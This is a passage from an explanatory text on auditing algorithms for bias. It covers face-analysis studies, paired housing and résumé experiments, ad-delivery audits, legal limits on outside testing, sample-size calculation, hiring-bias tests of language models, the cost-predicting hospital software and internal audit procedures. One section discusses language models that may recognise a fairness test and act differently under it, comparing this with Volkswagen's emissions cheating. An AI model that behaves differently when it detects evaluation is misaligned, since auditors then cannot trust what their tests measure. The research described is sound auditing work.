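A program can run exactly as written and still apply a bad rule. In 2011 the US State Department annulled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had drawn about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. A proof that the program had run as written would not have revealed the error, because the error was in the program itself. Nor would such a proof reveal the bias in a hiring program that applies the same biased weight to everybody. Designers can also build in a fairness requirement, but they have to choose one beforehand and predict how the system will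 behave with real applicants. Real Life's *Odd Numbers* makes the broader objection that algorithms alone can't hold other algorithms accountable.

### What an audit adds

An audit can measure how a system affects groups of people without anyone understanding how it reaches each result. That is its main advantage over published code, explanations and built-in guarantees, and it explains why opacity did so much to make audits popular. But an auditor who finds a gap in selection rates may not know the cause, and the finding may be out of date as soon as the vendor retrains the program. Those other methods can all help with these problems, so they are best seen as additions to auditing.

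An audit alone also doesn't complete the relationship that Bovens describes. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information, which forums then have to understand and use. The German Marshall Fund gives the example of Facebook, which commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaign groups. The audit covered the company's policies more than its algorithms. The auditors, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, published 89 pages of severe criticism in July 2020. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. Rashad Robinson, the president of the campaign group Color of Change, called the audit "a road map without a vehicle". The auditors had asked questions and passed judgement, but they had no power to make the company act on their findings.

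### Gender Shades

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft's research division tested whether face-analysis software worked equally well for everyone. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Each product labelled a photographed face as male or female. The companies' documentation did not include accuracy figures on existing tests of this task or identify the training data.

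The existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to measuring how accurate a program was for dark-skinned people. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one collection and 86.2% in another. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first, so a program could fail on most of them and still have high overall accuracy.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had relatively high shares of women and a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-grade Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers called the first three grades lighter and the last three darker. They judged sex from names, titles and appearance, using only the two categories the products offered.

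The table gives the share of each group that the products labelled with the wrong sex in April and May 2017:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| **Everyone** | **6.3%** | **10.0%** | **12.1%** |

(The paper calls its accuracy figure "positive predictive value", but the totals add up only if it is the share of each group that a product labelled correctly.)

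Random guessing would get half the faces wrong, so an error rate of 34.7% is very poor. About 271 of the parliamentarians were darker-skinned women, and IBM's product misclassified roughly 94 of them. These women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to about 72% of all mistakes, depending on the product. Looking at skin colour or sex alone would have hidden part of the problem. Face++ was slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, and the overwhelming majority of its errors were on women.

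Poor photographs could have produced a similar pattern. Cameras often expose lighter skin better, and the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analysing South Africa separately, because its parliament had good photographs and members of many skin colours. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. The other two products mislabelled about a third of the darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the figures for that group are uncertain, but the result is hard to attribute to photo quality.

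Skin colour itself may not have caused the software's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. They tested only the labelling of sex. Police forces use face recognition to identify people, a different task for which the study did not measure errors.

### Did naming the companies make them improve?

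*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not examined, Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in the first audit) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
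| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The improvements are far too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's product went from about 56 mistakes on darker-skinned women to about four. IBM's product improved much less and still got one in six wrong, though by 2018 it was more accurate than Amazon's and Kairos's.

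The comparison of companies with and without bad publicity does not prove that the publicity lowered error rates. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might also have halved by 2018, from an even worse start. The companies were also not assigned to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in artificial intelligence, and companies with that much money might have fixed the problem sooner even without the publicity.

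The companies' actions are better evidence that the audit influenced them. Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing so that the software would perform comparably across skin tones and sexes. The largest gains also came quickly and in the group that *Gender Shades* had singled out. Nevertheless, Vincent Conitzer, Gillian Hadfield and Shannon Vallor wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the response, though they think it clearly shows that companies could reduce the bias.

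Publicity probably sped up the work, at least at Microsoft, but these figures can't show by how much. Testing all five companies in 2017 and publishing only some of the results would have come much closer to measuring the effect, but it would also have meant not disclosing faults in products that people were using.

The improvement may also have been limited to photographs like those in the test. The companies knew what kind of test they had failed, and *Actionable Auditing* measured them on the same 1,270 portraits. Official portraits are easy to analyse because they are well lit and the people face the camera. A product might do well on them and still fail on a dim photograph from a shop's security camera.

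The companies had no duty to answer either study, and the researchers could penalise them only through bad publicity. Amazon publicly disputed the 2019 findings. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to US police. Two years later Microsoft began withdrawing the feature that labelled faces male or female. The figures from 2017 and 2018 therefore do not describe products now on sale.

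### From researchers to companies and legislators

Academics and journalists did most of the early work. Latanya Sweeney published a study of racial bias in online advertising in 2013, and Christian Sandvig and colleagues set out methods for auditing algorithms in 2014. ProPublica investigated the Northpointe risk score in 2016, and in 2019 researchers showed that software used by US hospitals underestimated the needs of Black patients.

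Bandy (2021) surveyed this research in *Problematic Machine Behavior* and found 62 audits of systems in public use. Twenty-nine looked for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 looked for discrimination. Twenty-five of the 62 audits covered search engines and 12 covered advertising systems. Researchers had audited what they could reach from outside, and Bandy found few studies of LinkedIn or TikTok and few audits of code.

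The large accountancy firms had begun to sell audits to the companies that make or use automated decision systems. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, cites service offerings from EY in 2018 and from Deloitte, KPMG and PwC in 2020. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a framework for auditing AI in 2018. Start-ups also began to sell audits, and the AI Now Institute cites a January 2022 news report about a new wave of these firms.

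Mökander attributes the growth of algorithmic auditing to pressure from companies, which wanted to protect their reputations and find problems early, and from governments, which wanted to control the risks without stopping innovation. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would require independent outsiders to check certain high-risk systems. New York City passed its law on hiring tools later that year. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of large platforms.

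Algorithmic auditing changed as it spread from independent researchers to hired professionals. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to audit and published results that embarrassed them. An accountancy firm works for a client, which usually decides what the firm examines and whether anyone else reads the report. Mökander describes a tension between researchers who audit to expose injustice and professionals whose audits are meant to reassure. The New York law and the Digital Services Act relied on hired professionals.

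## Black-box testing and its origin in discrimination experiments

Black-box testing means studying a system only through its inputs and outputs. *Gender Shades* was such a test, because Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the companies' code. Social scientists developed the method decades earlier to study estate agents and employers who were unlikely to admit to discriminating if asked.

### Pairs of testers

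Scholars and community groups began to test American housing agents in the 1950s (Oh and Yinger, 2015, *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*). A white tester and a Black tester separately visit the same agent about the same advertised home. The researchers assign them similar incomes and households, so they look like equally good customers, and train them to ask the same questions. Most studies also randomise who goes first. Afterwards each tester records on a form what the agent said and which homes they were shown.

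The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) took the method nationwide in 1977. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that about 300 Black and 300 white testers looked for homes in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD repeated the study in 1989, 2000 and 2012. Its *Housing Discrimination* reports that by 2012 agents had become less likely to refuse to meet minority customers but still told them about fewer homes. A minority buyer can't detect this difference alone, because they don't know how many homes a white buyer would have been shown.

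An agent may also show one tester fewer homes for an innocent reason, such as a sale between the two visits. Researchers therefore compare the share of tests in which the white tester saw more homes with the share in which the Black tester did. In 2012, the first share was 9 percentage points higher.

But two people always differ in more than race, and researchers can't assign a race to a person at random. In the 1989 and 2000 studies, the testers also knew the purpose of the research, which might have affected how they behaved or what they wrote down. Some testers had upsetting experiences. In 1989, one agent saw a Black tester getting out of a car and hurriedly drove away.

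Researchers also sent pairs to job interviews, where small differences in manner could matter even more. They matched the testers on height, age, dialect and hairstyle and trained them for days, but critics doubted that this made them interchangeable. Testers were expensive, so a study might use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

### The résumé experiment

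The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided these problems by sending employers résumés instead of people. They took real résumés from two job websites, removed the names, and sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality. They sent altered Boston résumés to employers in Chicago, and vice versa, so that no employer would come across the original applicant.

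They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common among babies of one race. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped names, such as Jerome, that many people did not recognise as Black.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. In each pair, one résumé, chosen at random, had a Black-sounding name and the other had a white-sounding name. The researchers then counted callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

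| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Higher-quality résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |
| **All résumés (2,435 in each group)** | **9.65%** | **6.45%** | **3.20** |

Applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of experience. They also benefited more from a better résumé, which raised their callback rate by 2.29 percentage points. The gain for applicants with Black-sounding names was only 0.51 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

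Assigning the names at random allows a claim about cause. In ordinary hiring records, Black and white applicants may differ in ways that the employer noticed but the researcher can't see. In this experiment, the same résumé might go out under the name Emily one week and Lakisha the next. Experience, employment gaps and home addresses were therefore balanced between the two groups, apart from chance differences, whose likely size can be calculated. If names had no effect, a gap as large as 3.2 percentage points would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. The experiment shows that the names changed employers' decisions, though it doesn't by itself show what employers inferred from them.

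The experiment is also weak evidence about any particular employer. No applicant heard back from 83% of the adverts. About 8.4% of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones, but four résumés per employer are too few to tell which employers would have done so consistently. Someone testing software, by contrast, can send thousands of applications to the same system.

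### Arrest adverts

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney applied the idea to online advertising. A search for her name had brought up an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records. The company had no arrest record for her. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), she collected the full names of 2,184 real people whose first names were much more common among Black babies, such as DeShawn, or among white babies, such as Jill. In the autumn of 2012 she searched for each name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site to which Google supplied adverts. She cleared the browser's history before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the result.

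The table shows how many of Instant Checkmate's adverts suggested an arrest:

| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google.com | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

(The paper elsewhere gives 544 arrest adverts on Reuters.com instead of 599. The lower figure seems to leave out one version of the advert, which appeared 55 times.)

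Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. But the percentages in the table leave out people whose names brought up no Instant Checkmate advert. Sweeney searched for 835 Black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones. If all of them count, the gap is far larger: about 40% of the Black-identifying names brought up an arrest advert on Google.com, compared with 4% of the white-identifying names. The percentages in the table are more useful for studying how the wording was chosen, while these show more accurately how often an employer would see the word "arrested" next to an applicant's name.

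The adverts depended on a person's full name, so Sweeney had to use real names rather than pair first names and surnames at random. Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference may have come from the public. An advertiser could supply several versions of an advert, and Google's software showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever drew the most clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black, the software would have come to show it more often for such names. Sweeney couldn't tell from outside whether the advertiser, Google or the public was responsible, and this kind of uncertainty is one reason some researchers consider black-box access insufficient.

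### Five ways to test a platform

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) set out five designs for studying online platforms and admitted that some of them stretched the word "audit".

In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. One precedent involved SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines built for travel agents. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and American arranged for that flight to be one of its own. In 1984 US regulators required booking systems to disclose how they ordered flights. Reading code can reveal a rule that crude, but few companies share their code, and it can be hard to interpret. Even experts publicly disagreed about how to interpret the published part of the ranking code for Reddit, a discussion site.

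The second design is a survey of users, who report what a platform showed them or agree to share their results. Researchers can learn what real people see without interfering with the platform. But they can't assign users to groups at random, so if poorer people get worse search results, the cause could be what they searched for. The sample also has to include enough people from each group. People misremember or misreport what they did online, and although software that saves each page automatically solves the memory problem, it makes users less willing to take part in studies of their health or money.

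Scraping means using a program to request many pages and record what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic used it to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 categories. Scraping works well for information that anyone can see, such as prices or listings. It can't show how a platform treats different kinds of user, because the program doesn't simulate them. Platforms often forbid automated downloading in their terms of service.

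Audits with simulated users, or "sock puppets", come closest to the résumé experiment. Researchers create accounts that differ in one trait and use a program to operate them. Because researchers can assign the trait at random, this design gives the best evidence about cause. It can also cover topics that real users might not want to discuss, such as HIV status. However, fake accounts usually break the platform's rules, and a large number of them could distort the system under study.

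Researchers can also recruit users to run the tests by hand, for example by paying people in twenty countries to run the same search and save the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, because rules against automated access would not normally apply to a person using an ordinary account. Paying recruits is expensive when a test needs thousands of cases, and recruits who pretend to have a trait still put false information into the system.

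### The legal risk to outside testers

American researchers worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted as unauthorised access. One researcher who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms* received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal.

Sandvig and several other researchers challenged the law in 2016. The group included Wilson and Mislove, who later examined the pymetrics software. The group planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to look for discrimination, and argued that the First Amendment protected such research. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. The researchers therefore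 had no reason to fear prosecution, so the judge dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question.

That ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) but left open whether violating a contract's limits on access can break it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites.

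A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or shut down the researcher's accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts. Their data came from volunteers who had installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts they saw, and the researchers had used no fake profiles. Even a study of willing users therefore depended in practice on the platform allowing it.

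### A test step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the call centre's program treats men and women differently. The auditor decides how to signal gender, for example with first names, then takes a varied set of applications and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Everything else has to match, and changing the name isn't enough if an application also mentions a women's hockey team.

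The auditor submits both copies to the same version of the program, in random order and close together in time, and compares how many applications it recommends from each set. The auditor can also look for a pattern in the pairs where only one copy succeeds.

The last step is to allow for chance. The program may always give the same application the same score, but the auditor has tested only some of the applications it might receive, and a different selection would give a slightly different gap. The auditor has to decide in advance how many to test. Two conventions are common. If there is no real gap, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. If there is a gap of the size the auditor cares about, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. For two separate groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly:

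n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. If the program recommends 10% of men and 8% of women, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 applications in each group.

| Rates to tell apart | Applications needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 |
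| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 9.65% and 6.45% (the résumé experiment) | 1,130 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan had 2,435 résumés in each group, about twice as many as they needed to detect the gap they found, but too few to be likely to detect a gap of one percentage point.

Matched pairs can reduce these numbers considerably. The two applications in a pair are equally strong and tend to get the same answer, so much of the variation cancels out. If the program gives different answers to only 6% of the pairs, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap. Each pair has to use a different application, because sending in one application 1,200 times under new names would show only how the program treats that application.

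### Matched résumés and language models

Some employers now screen applicants with large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to respond to written requests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a résumé experiment on 14 such models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

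The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They sent the profiles one at a time and set the models to give their most likely answer, so that repeating a question would normally produce the same result. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. In a second test, the researchers compared men's and women's names on 13 of the models.

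The table gives results for six of the models. A positive gap favours white-sounding or men's names:

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
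| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

\* Small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs its answer was "yes" only for the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only for the one with the Black-sounding name. If names made no difference, those 1,396 pairs would have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

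How large the two-point gap looks depends on whether one compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. The model accepted roughly 90% of the candidates with Black-sounding names and 92% of the others, so the impact ratio was about 0.98. But it rejected candidates with Black-sounding names about a quarter more often, at roughly 10% compared with 8%.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and none significantly favoured white-sounding ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that newer training methods caused it. The results fit that explanation, but they include only one model from 2023, and another from that year might have behaved differently. The researchers also didn't test any training method.

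In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would be expected to reach significance at the 5% level by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 gaps met it. In hiring, candidates with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any group difference in the rankings.

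Their work also shows how easily a test can go wrong. When the researchers reworded the instructions, Black-sounding names appeared to lose 0.32 points. They noticed that they had attached the two groups' names to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference almost vanished.

The result can also depend on what the auditor asks for, since a "yes" or "no" answer would not show a difference in pay. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés. Each model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, but those versions also described men as "decisive" where the female versions described women as "empathetic". With identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the researchers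 told them to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when the role was a senior expert.

These experiments test language models on their own, but employers use products built around them. The vendor may add its own instructions or combine the model's answer with other scores. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Evaluating those claims would require testing Workday's software as employers had set it up, because a test of the language model alone wouldn't settle them.

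### What a name conveys

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so employers who turned down Lakisha might have been reacting to the class they assumed she came from. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for evidence of this in the birth certificates, which recorded the education of each baby's mother. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and the callback rates for the names.

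The researchers also assigned addresses at random, which gave them a second check. Applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods received more callbacks. If employers had taken a Black-sounding name as a sign of poverty, a good address should have reassured them and helped applicants with such names most, but it helped both groups about equally.

This makes class an unlikely explanation for most of the gap in that experiment, but doesn't rule it out for other names or for software. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that names also convey education, income and citizenship. *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that Hispanic-sounding names do not isolate race, since readers may also take them to signal foreign birth.

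Using many names prevents any single name from determining the result. Among white-identifying names, Sweeney found that Dustin drew arrest adverts 81% of the time on Reuters.com, compared with 23% for Jill. A tester who used only those two names could have been misled. Other signals of race have their own problems. Membership of a Black engineers' society, for example, also gives information about an applicant's interests and contacts.

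The distinction may not matter much for some purposes. If a program marks down Black-sounding names because it associates them with poverty, people with those names still lose interviews.

### Systems that change or recognise a test

A company can update its software halfway through a test. If the auditor sends all the men's applications in March and all the women's in April, an update at the end of March could look like discrimination. Submitting the two copies together prevents this. The auditor can also resubmit a fixed set of applications every week and watch for changes in the scores. Sweeney collected more adverts from 30 websites before announcing her findings, because she knew the adverts could easily change afterwards.

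Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A company that knew which applications came from an auditor could also treat them differently.

Language models may recognise a test without being programmed to. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names associated with different races and asked for a ranking. The models ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test for fairness or bias 89% of the time.

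The models may have ranked the candidates equally because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed ties, not because they were hiding a preference. They also gave equal rankings when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described the request as a test just as often. When the researchers spread the names across applications of different quality, the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time, so disguising a test can work. Even so, a model's description of a request is weak evidence of what produced its ranking.

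An outside tester's applications are much harder for a company to spot than a file from an auditor it has hired, because they arrive one at a time through the ordinary form, on different days and mixed with everyone else's.

### Testing without consent

That advantage depends on not asking permission, whereas a financial auditor works with the company's agreement and has a right to see its records. Employers in a résumé experiment don't know that they are taking part. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the usual rule of informed consent and wastes innocent people's time, and that only an important question can justify it. In 2001 a business professor at Columbia University wrote to New York restaurants falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him, apparently to study customer service. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Testing software wastes far less of anyone's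 time, since a few thousand extra requests would add little to a large platform's load.

A financial auditor also starts from the managers' assertions, while the tester needs no statement from the company. Sweeney could test whether Google's adverts were fair without Google first claiming that they were, and she could choose a question that neither company had an interest in raising.

Testers choose which question to ask, but their findings also cover only that question. A financial auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, while a tester reports a specific finding, such as a gap of 3.2 points between two sets of names in certain jobs in Boston and Chicago. Finding no gap is not equivalent to a clean audit opinion, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn readers not to treat their result as a certificate of fairness. They varied only race and sex, so a model that passed might still mark down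 older or disabled applicants.

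## Documentation review and access to the inside of a system

A matched-pair test can show that a program marks people down for their names, but it rarely shows why. To find the cause, an auditor usually has to learn how the organisation built the system and what it has done with it since. In a documentation review, the auditor reads the organisation's records, interviews the people who made them and checks both against the system itself. For the call-centre program, the auditor might ask for these records:

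| Record | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Whether the company uses the program for the jobs the vendor had in mind |
| Choice of target variable | Why the vendor chose supervisors' ratings, and whether anyone asked if the ratings were fair |
| Data records | Whose files the vendor used, from which years, and which files it threw out |
| Test results | Selection and error rates for each group, including results that looked bad |
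| Change log | When the vendor retrained the program and when the company moved the threshold |
| Complaints | Whether several rejected applicants reported the same problem, and what happened next |
| Sign-offs | Who approved the program, and what they knew at the time |

The auditor learns most by reading these records together. Suppose the test results date from March, when the threshold was 60, and the change log shows that the company raised it to 70 in April. The tests may have been careful, but they describe a version of the program that the company no longer uses.

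### The hospital software that predicted cost

The choice of target variable can matter more than anything else in the file. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They obtained records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The records included the software's inputs (insurance claims), its scores, and medical data showing how ill each patient turned out to be. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

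Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The researchers ran a simulation to measure how this affected selection. They compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which real software has to predict, it is a better measure of the disparity than of what improved software would achieve.

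The software did not use race. It predicted a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which its maker treated as a stand-in for medical need. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own prejudices.

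This software would have passed several ordinary checks. An auditor who tested its accuracy at predicting cost would have found similar results for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. A matched-pair test would have found no difference by race, because two patients with identical records would have received identical scores. Selection rates would also have looked reassuring, since Black patients made up about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the patients selected. The software picked them more often than white patients, but still less often than their health warranted.

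The industry already knew that such software predicted cost, because the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products, including this one, by how well they did so. A reader who knew that spending depends on access to care might have become suspicious on seeing "total costs" in the documentation. But to find the disparity, someone had to compare the scores with a different outcome, and the hospital's medical records made that possible.

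The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target variable:

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

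Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but found somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. The software's maker later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the company worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

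### Datasheets and model cards

Many developers never write down such choices, so researchers have proposed standard forms for recording them. In 2018, Timnit Gebru, who had worked on *Gender Shades*, and her colleagues proposed one called the datasheet. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset explains how its creators gathered the data, whether the data concern people and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of collecting them.

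Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document that describes a trained model's intended uses, how its developers built it, what they assumed, and how well it works for different groups of people.

An honestly completed model card can still mislead. The maker of the hospital software could have truthfully reported equal accuracy for Black and white patients when the software was predicting the cost of their care rather than their health needs.

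### An internal audit in five stages

Gebru and Mitchell also helped to write a procedure for using these documents. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an audit that a company's own staff can carry out before launching a product. It has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce or collect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply | An ethical review and a forecast of the product's social effects |
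| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and begin a list of possible failures | A map of the people and the system, and a report on the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and see what is missing | A checklist, datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
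| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | A plan for repairs, a file on the product's history and a summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering in aerospace and other fields, where engineers go through a design asking how each part could fail and what would follow. The history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to document each stage of development so that an inspector can reconstruct their decisions.

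Raji and colleagues work through two examples using invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its failures are mostly annoying, but they would affect people with autism and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for photographs more than others. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. It also describes 85.8% of them as darker-skinned. The two skin-colour figures are almost certainly swapped, since the photographs are mostly of light-skinned celebrities, but nobody could tell that from the datasheet alone. The company could retrain the model on more varied photographs and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

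The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false positive might lead officials to separate a family, and a false negative might leave a child in danger. The auditors might recommend abandoning the project. Outside auditors usually arrive too late to recommend this, after a system has begun to affect people.

Both cases are invented, so they show how the procedure works but not how often it would catch a real fault. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests. They also expect documents to be scattered or missing, and allow auditors to write them afterwards or make the product team do so. That is better than no record, but people who describe a decision a year later may remember their reasons as better than they were.

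### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks the accounts of Dutch ministries every year. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it also set out a framework for examining algorithms, because the government had no basic requirements of its own. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethical considerations, and general IT controls, such as limits on who can log in and make changes.

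The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied this framework to algorithms from nine organisations, chosen partly for their effect on the public and their risk. Three met all the basic requirements:

| Result | What the algorithms did |
|---|---|
| Met all the requirements | Matched traffic fines to number plates; decided whether drivers were medically fit; checked benefit payments |
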